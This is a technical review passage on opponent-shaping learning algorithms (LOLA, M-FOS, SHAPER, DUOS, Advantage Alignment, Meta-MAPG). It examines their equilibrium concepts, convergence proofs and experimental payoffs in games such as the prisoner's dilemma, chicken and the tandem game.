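One defence of LOLA is that players who anticipate reactions should not be expected to stop at fixed points of the original game. Chasnov, Fiez and Ratliff, in *Opponent Anticipation via Conjectural Variations*, a short paper for a 2019 workshop, give a definition that suits this view. For player 1, the condition for a general conjectural variations equilibrium is

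∇₁L¹ + c∇₂L¹ = 0,

where c is the conjectured change in the opponent's parameter for each unit increase in player 1's (a matrix when there are several parameters). If the players conjecture that their opponents learn naively, the rest points of the original LOLA, without the correction for the opponent's movement, satisfy this condition. In the variant of the cyclic game with α = 0.1, that version rests where the losses are −0.119 and −0.079, again better for both than the SFP.

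The definition does not require that the players benefit. In the tandem game, the original LOLA settles at s = x + y = 1.25, which satisfies the same condition but is worse for both players than the corresponding SFP. Chasnov and colleagues acknowledge that players may have a reason to deviate from such points and add a second-order condition to address this, but LOLA's point in the tandem game satisfies that condition too. Their paper reports a more equitable solution in one game, but that game is zero-sum, so the players could not both have gained.

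Calderone and colleagues describe the incentives at a conjectural variations equilibrium more carefully, saying that no player wants to deviate "according to their own beliefs". They also study a stricter version in which those beliefs must match how the opponent actually plays, and cite experiments in which this version modelled the joint adaptation of people and machines well. LOLA's rest points do not meet the stricter standard because each player keeps predicting a step that its opponent never takes. This is also true in the variant of the cyclic game, where the mistaken players both benefit.

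*Conjectural Variation*, a textbook section on competition between firms (Rasmusen, 1999), objects that an equilibrium in which nobody is mistaken is possible only if each firm conjectures that the other will not respond. Rasmusen's examples in which two firms choose how much to produce are closely parallel to the tandem game, where the condition above puts the rest point at s = 1/(1 + c).

| Conjectured response to one extra unit | Two firms | Tandem game |
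|---|---|---|
| Cut back by one unit (c = −1) | Output rises to the competitive level | No rest point; both riders accelerate forever |
| No response (c = 0) | Nash equilibrium | s = 1, the SFPs |
| Match it (c = 1) | Output falls to the cartel level, if costs are identical | s = 1/2, the lowest losses for both riders |

For the original LOLA in the tandem game, c is −2α, so each player expects the other to yield and pushes too hard. If they expected each other to match every push, they would still be wrong, but they would reach the best outcome for both. A mistaken conjecture can help or harm the players, depending on its direction. LOLA derives that direction from the opponent's naive learning rule rather than from the players' common interest.

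Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretical Perspectives on Active Equilibria*, treat each player's learning rule as part of its strategy. In an active equilibrium, no player can raise its long-run average reward by changing its initial policy or its learning rule. Nash equilibrium is the special case in which nobody learns. In one example, two players take turns getting the outcome they prefer, and each averages a reward of 1.5.

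Kim and colleagues present this as an improvement on Nash equilibrium, but alternating is already a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, because neither player can gain by deviating in any round. They also find mutual cooperation in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the only Nash outcome is mutual defection. But their definition averages rewards over an infinite horizon, which leaves out the gain from defecting in the last round. They note that LOLA also reaches cooperation, but do not show that LOLA's rest points are active equilibria in general.

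The tandem game is the natural objection to all these defences. When α = 0.1, both players do worse at LOLA's rest point than at the SFP with the same difference x − y. But both would do better still at s = 1/2, so the objection also applies to the SFP. The SFP's advantage is that neither player can gain by moving alone, as either could at LOLA's rest point.

In the variant of the cyclic game, each player could gain by moving alone from LOLA's rest point, just as each could gain by defecting from mutual cooperation in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. But both are better off at LOLA's rest point than at the stable fixed point, the only point where neither has an incentive to move alone.

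## Do later opponent-shaping methods avoid the problem?

Later methods still learn or assume that the opponent will react, though they do not calculate its next naive step as LOLA does. Model-free opponent shaping, its adaptation to language models, and Advantage Alignment all lack a proof of local convergence to stable fixed points (SFPs). A theorem from May 2026 guarantees local convergence for a related method, but only if the players stop shaping or gradually phase it out.

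### Learning over the opponent's whole training run

Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats the opponent's training as an outer game. At each step of this game, the M-FOS player sees both players' latest policies and chooses its policy for the next episode, while the opponent updates by its own rule. After 100 steps, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm or an evolutionary search adjusts the M-FOS player to raise its total payoff. The player doesn't need a formula for the opponent's learning rule or the derivative of a predicted step.

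M-FOS therefore has no built-in assumption that the opponent will yield, but training can produce one. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), an M-FOS player trained against a naive learner averaged −0.51 per round, while the naive learner averaged −2.14, which is less than it would get from constant mutual defection.

Two M-FOS players can also cooperate. They averaged −1.01 each in the IPD and −0.01 each in chicken, where two LOLA players nearly always crashed. To get this result, Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS players against naive learners, then gradually replaced the naive learners with other M-FOS players. They needed this schedule because two M-FOS players are in effect naive learners in the outer game, and Lu and colleagues warn that such learning is unstable and depends heavily on the starting point.

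The Cooperative AI Foundation's article on M-FOS describes SOS as the only shaping method proved so far to preserve SFPs in all differentiable games. It leaves open whether M-FOS can do the same and whether two M-FOS players might learn a bad equilibrium.

### When both players have learned that opponents yield

*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS players trained against naive learners commonly exploit them, while those trained against each other learn to reciprocate. In their tournament, Lee and colleagues tested how an exploitative shaper fares against a copy of itself. They included SHAPER, a simpler relative of M-FOS that uses a single neural network whose memory lasts across episodes. Scores again run from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best.

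| Method | Training opponents | IPD | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Naive learners | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.970 |
| SHAPER | Naive learners | 0.327 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| DUOS | Mixed, including copies of itself | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |

M-FOS and SHAPER did very well against their own copies in the stag hunt, where both players want the same outcome. In chicken they did far worse than naive learners, who scored 0.848. Lee and colleagues suggest that both methods had mainly learned to exploit, since both drove straight. When the researchers instead trained M-FOS players against each other, the players scored 1.028 in the IPD, higher than every tournament entrant.

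*The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024) offers an explanation of this pattern by calculating what happens if both players act as Stackelberg leaders. A Stackelberg leader commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other player will then choose its best response. In the tandem game, the best response always restores x + y = 1, so a leader who controls x has a loss of 1 − 2x and wants x as large as possible. If both players lead, they choose x = y = 3, apparently the largest value allowed, and each has a loss of 30, compared with zero at the symmetric SFP. In chicken, each gets −100, the payoff for a crash, but in a stag hunt both hunt the stag and each get 10.

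A longer horizon can therefore make arrogance worse. LOLA counts on one small concession, while a leader counts on the opponent's complete adjustment.

DUOS, Lee and colleagues' own method, learns an update rule from experience. Two copies cooperated in 93.4 per cent of rounds in the IPD, but during self-play training each copy was rewarded with the average of both players' payoffs. This makes self-play training a fully cooperative game, and in such games even LOLA's shaping term vanishes at fixed points. When DUOS played chicken against two other shapers, M-FOS and SHAPER, neither side yielded and they mostly crashed.

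### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, from October 2025, adapts the model-free approach to a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. The opponent updates its parameters after every 20-round episode. The shaper updates only after five episodes, so it is rewarded for how its play affects the opponent's learning. The shaper's prompt contains the last round's actions and a running count of earlier outcomes.

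| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

These are average payoffs per round after training, from five runs with a shaper and five or ten without one. They show that one language model can steer another's learning, with good results in the stag hunt but at the opponent's expense in the other two games.

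These results are not evidence of convergence to an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, so it had a strong incentive to change its learned policy.

The study never pairs two shapers, so it cannot show whether they would be arrogant towards each other. In chicken, the shaper learned early in training to stop swerving, which forced its opponent to swerve. Two players trained this way might well crash, as SHAPER's copies did in Lee and colleagues' tournament, but nobody seems to have tested this with language models.

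### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces the predicted parameter step with the assumption that the more valuable an action is to the opponent, the more often the opponent chooses it. A player can then influence the opponent by changing the value of the opponent's actions.

The method uses advantages, which measure how much better a player can expect to do after the current actions than it would on average in the same situation. If A¹ and A² are the two players' advantages, player 1 replaces its own advantage in round t with

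A¹ₜ + βγ(Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ)A²ₜ,

where the sum covers earlier rounds k, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of shaping. If player 1 has done better than expected so far, the extra term favours actions that help player 2. If it has done worse, the term favours actions that hurt player 2.

Player 1 still assumes that player 2 will respond to incentives. This assumption is weaker than LOLA's, because player 1 doesn't expect player 2 to yield in response to player 1's latest parameter step. But it is still inexact when both players use the method, since each learns from a modified advantage and not from its own payoff alone.

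Duque and colleagues state a theorem that the method preserves Nash equilibria, meaning that its extra term is zero at any equilibrium. This would not prove convergence, because players who stay at an equilibrium need not return to it after a small disturbance. The theorem would also apply to bad equilibria such as mutual defection.

The proof also has a gap. It shows that at an equilibrium, every action a player uses is equally good for that player. But A²ₜ in player 1's update also reflects how player 1's action affects player 2, and this effect need not be zero.

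The problem appears in a two-round game. The players first play matching pennies for a stake of 1, and player 1 then chooses whether to give player 2 a prize worth 1, without affecting its own payoff. Suppose both players show heads half the time, and player 1 gives the prize half the time whatever happened in the first round. Neither player can gain by deviating, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

If player 1 won the first round, its past advantage is +1. Giving the prize then has an advantage of +½ for player 2, and withholding it has an advantage of −½. The extra term therefore pushes player 1 towards giving the prize after a win and, by the same reasoning, towards withholding it after a loss, so player 1 leaves the equilibrium.

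The cause is the same kind of cross-effect that makes LOLA's χ nonzero at some fixed points. The theorem's conclusion does hold when both players' choices are deterministic, because all the advantages they observe are then zero. But this makes the update zero whether or not the players are at an equilibrium.

Another theorem in the paper presents LOLA as a form of Advantage Alignment, but the proof drops LOLA's shaping term and keeps only LookAhead's correction. The theorem therefore connects Advantage Alignment with LookAhead, and it doesn't establish whether Advantage Alignment shares LOLA's arrogance.

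The experimental evidence concerns payoffs. Over ten runs in the IPD, pairs of Advantage Alignment players learned policies close to tit-for-tat. In Commons Harvest, where players share apple bushes that die if overharvested, five copies of an Advantage Alignment agent played alongside two exploitative players. The copies scored 1.63 on a normalised scale, against 0.94 for the best alternative, but the agent was the best of ten trained. Duque and colleagues did not test the method on chicken or the tandem game. Lee and colleagues excluded Advantage Alignment from their tournament because it failed their reproduction checks.

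### An application to investment

In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to a simulated economy. Five companies decide how much to spend on reducing climate risk, and three investors decide which companies to fund. The default simulation was not a clear social dilemma, so the researchers made spending on climate risk 70 times as effective.

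Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It also reduced climate risk to the lowest possible level, 0.48, with less spending than PPO needed. With Advantage Alignment, all companies shared one set of parameters and all investors shared another. PPO did worse with this sharing, so the study compared each method in its better version.

These results are again about payoffs. The study's formal proofs establish when a simplified version of the economy is a social dilemma, but do not cover whether the learners converge.

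Its explanation for the good outcomes does suggest a link with SOS. Each player estimates its future payoff with a second network, the critic. While the players improve, the critic's estimates lag behind, so the players' past advantages tend to look positive. The extra term then gives weight to the other players' advantages, much as if everyone were maximising a shared payoff. This cooperative bias fades as the critic catches up.

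However, SOS reduces shaping based on ξ, whereas a critic can become accurate anywhere, not only near fixed points. An accurate critic also does not remove the whole shaping term. In the two-round game above, player 1's past advantages average exactly zero, so there is no cooperative bias, but the extra term still moves player 1 away from the equilibrium.

### A convergence theorem that requires the shaping to fade

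Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) give the closest recent counterpart to the SOS guarantees in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*. They studied Meta-MAPG, which differentiates through several future learning steps of both the player and its opponents. Meta-MAPG's update is the naive gradient plus a correction of strength λ.

Their theory concerns Nash equilibria where naive learning pulls the players towards the equilibrium from every direction. This requires H to be positive definite, which excludes SFPs such as the origin of the cyclic game. With a constant λ, the correction moves the rest point away from the equilibrium by a distance roughly proportional to λ.

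The same calculation puts LOLA's displacement from an SFP at about αH⁻¹χ for small α, provided H is invertible. In the version of the tandem game with a single SFP at x = y = 0.476, this formula predicts that LOLA with α = 0.01 will settle 0.0091 above the SFP in each parameter. The exact figure is 0.0094.

To remove the displacement, Shcherbinin and colleagues propose shaping first and then letting λ fall to zero. They prove that the players converge to the equilibrium with probability 1, even with sampled gradients, if

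- they are close enough to it when the fading begins, and stay close;
- the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule;
- the products of λ and the learning rate have a finite sum.

Setting both λ and the learning rate to 1/t meets the last two conditions, but shaping may fade before the players get close enough.

The paper also argues that shaping enlarges the region from which players reach a good equilibrium, if the correction points suitably towards that equilibrium. The proof compares two guaranteed minimum sizes for such regions, but a larger minimum does not prove that the true region is larger, so the evidence for this claim has to come from the experiments.

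In a single-round stag hunt, Meta-MAPG raised the share of starting points that led to cooperation from 27.0 per cent under naive learning to 42.6 per cent. In the IPD, it raised the success rate, measured over 100 runs, from 8 to 37 per cent. Nearly all of the gain came from the part of the correction that influences the opponent's learning. Using only the part that concerns the player's own future learning gave the same success rates as naive learning.

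Letting the shaping fade made no measurable difference in the stag hunt. In 80 runs of each version, 42.5 per cent ended in cooperation with fading and 41.25 per cent without it. The experiment is a weak test of the theorem because the players' parameters are log-odds. Cooperating with probability 1 would require an infinite parameter, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The approach failed with neural networks in a cooperative cooking game, where none of the 25 runs that switched shaping off at a fixed time succeeded. Shcherbinin and colleagues point out that this does not contradict their theorem, because the players had not reliably reached a suitable region before the switch.
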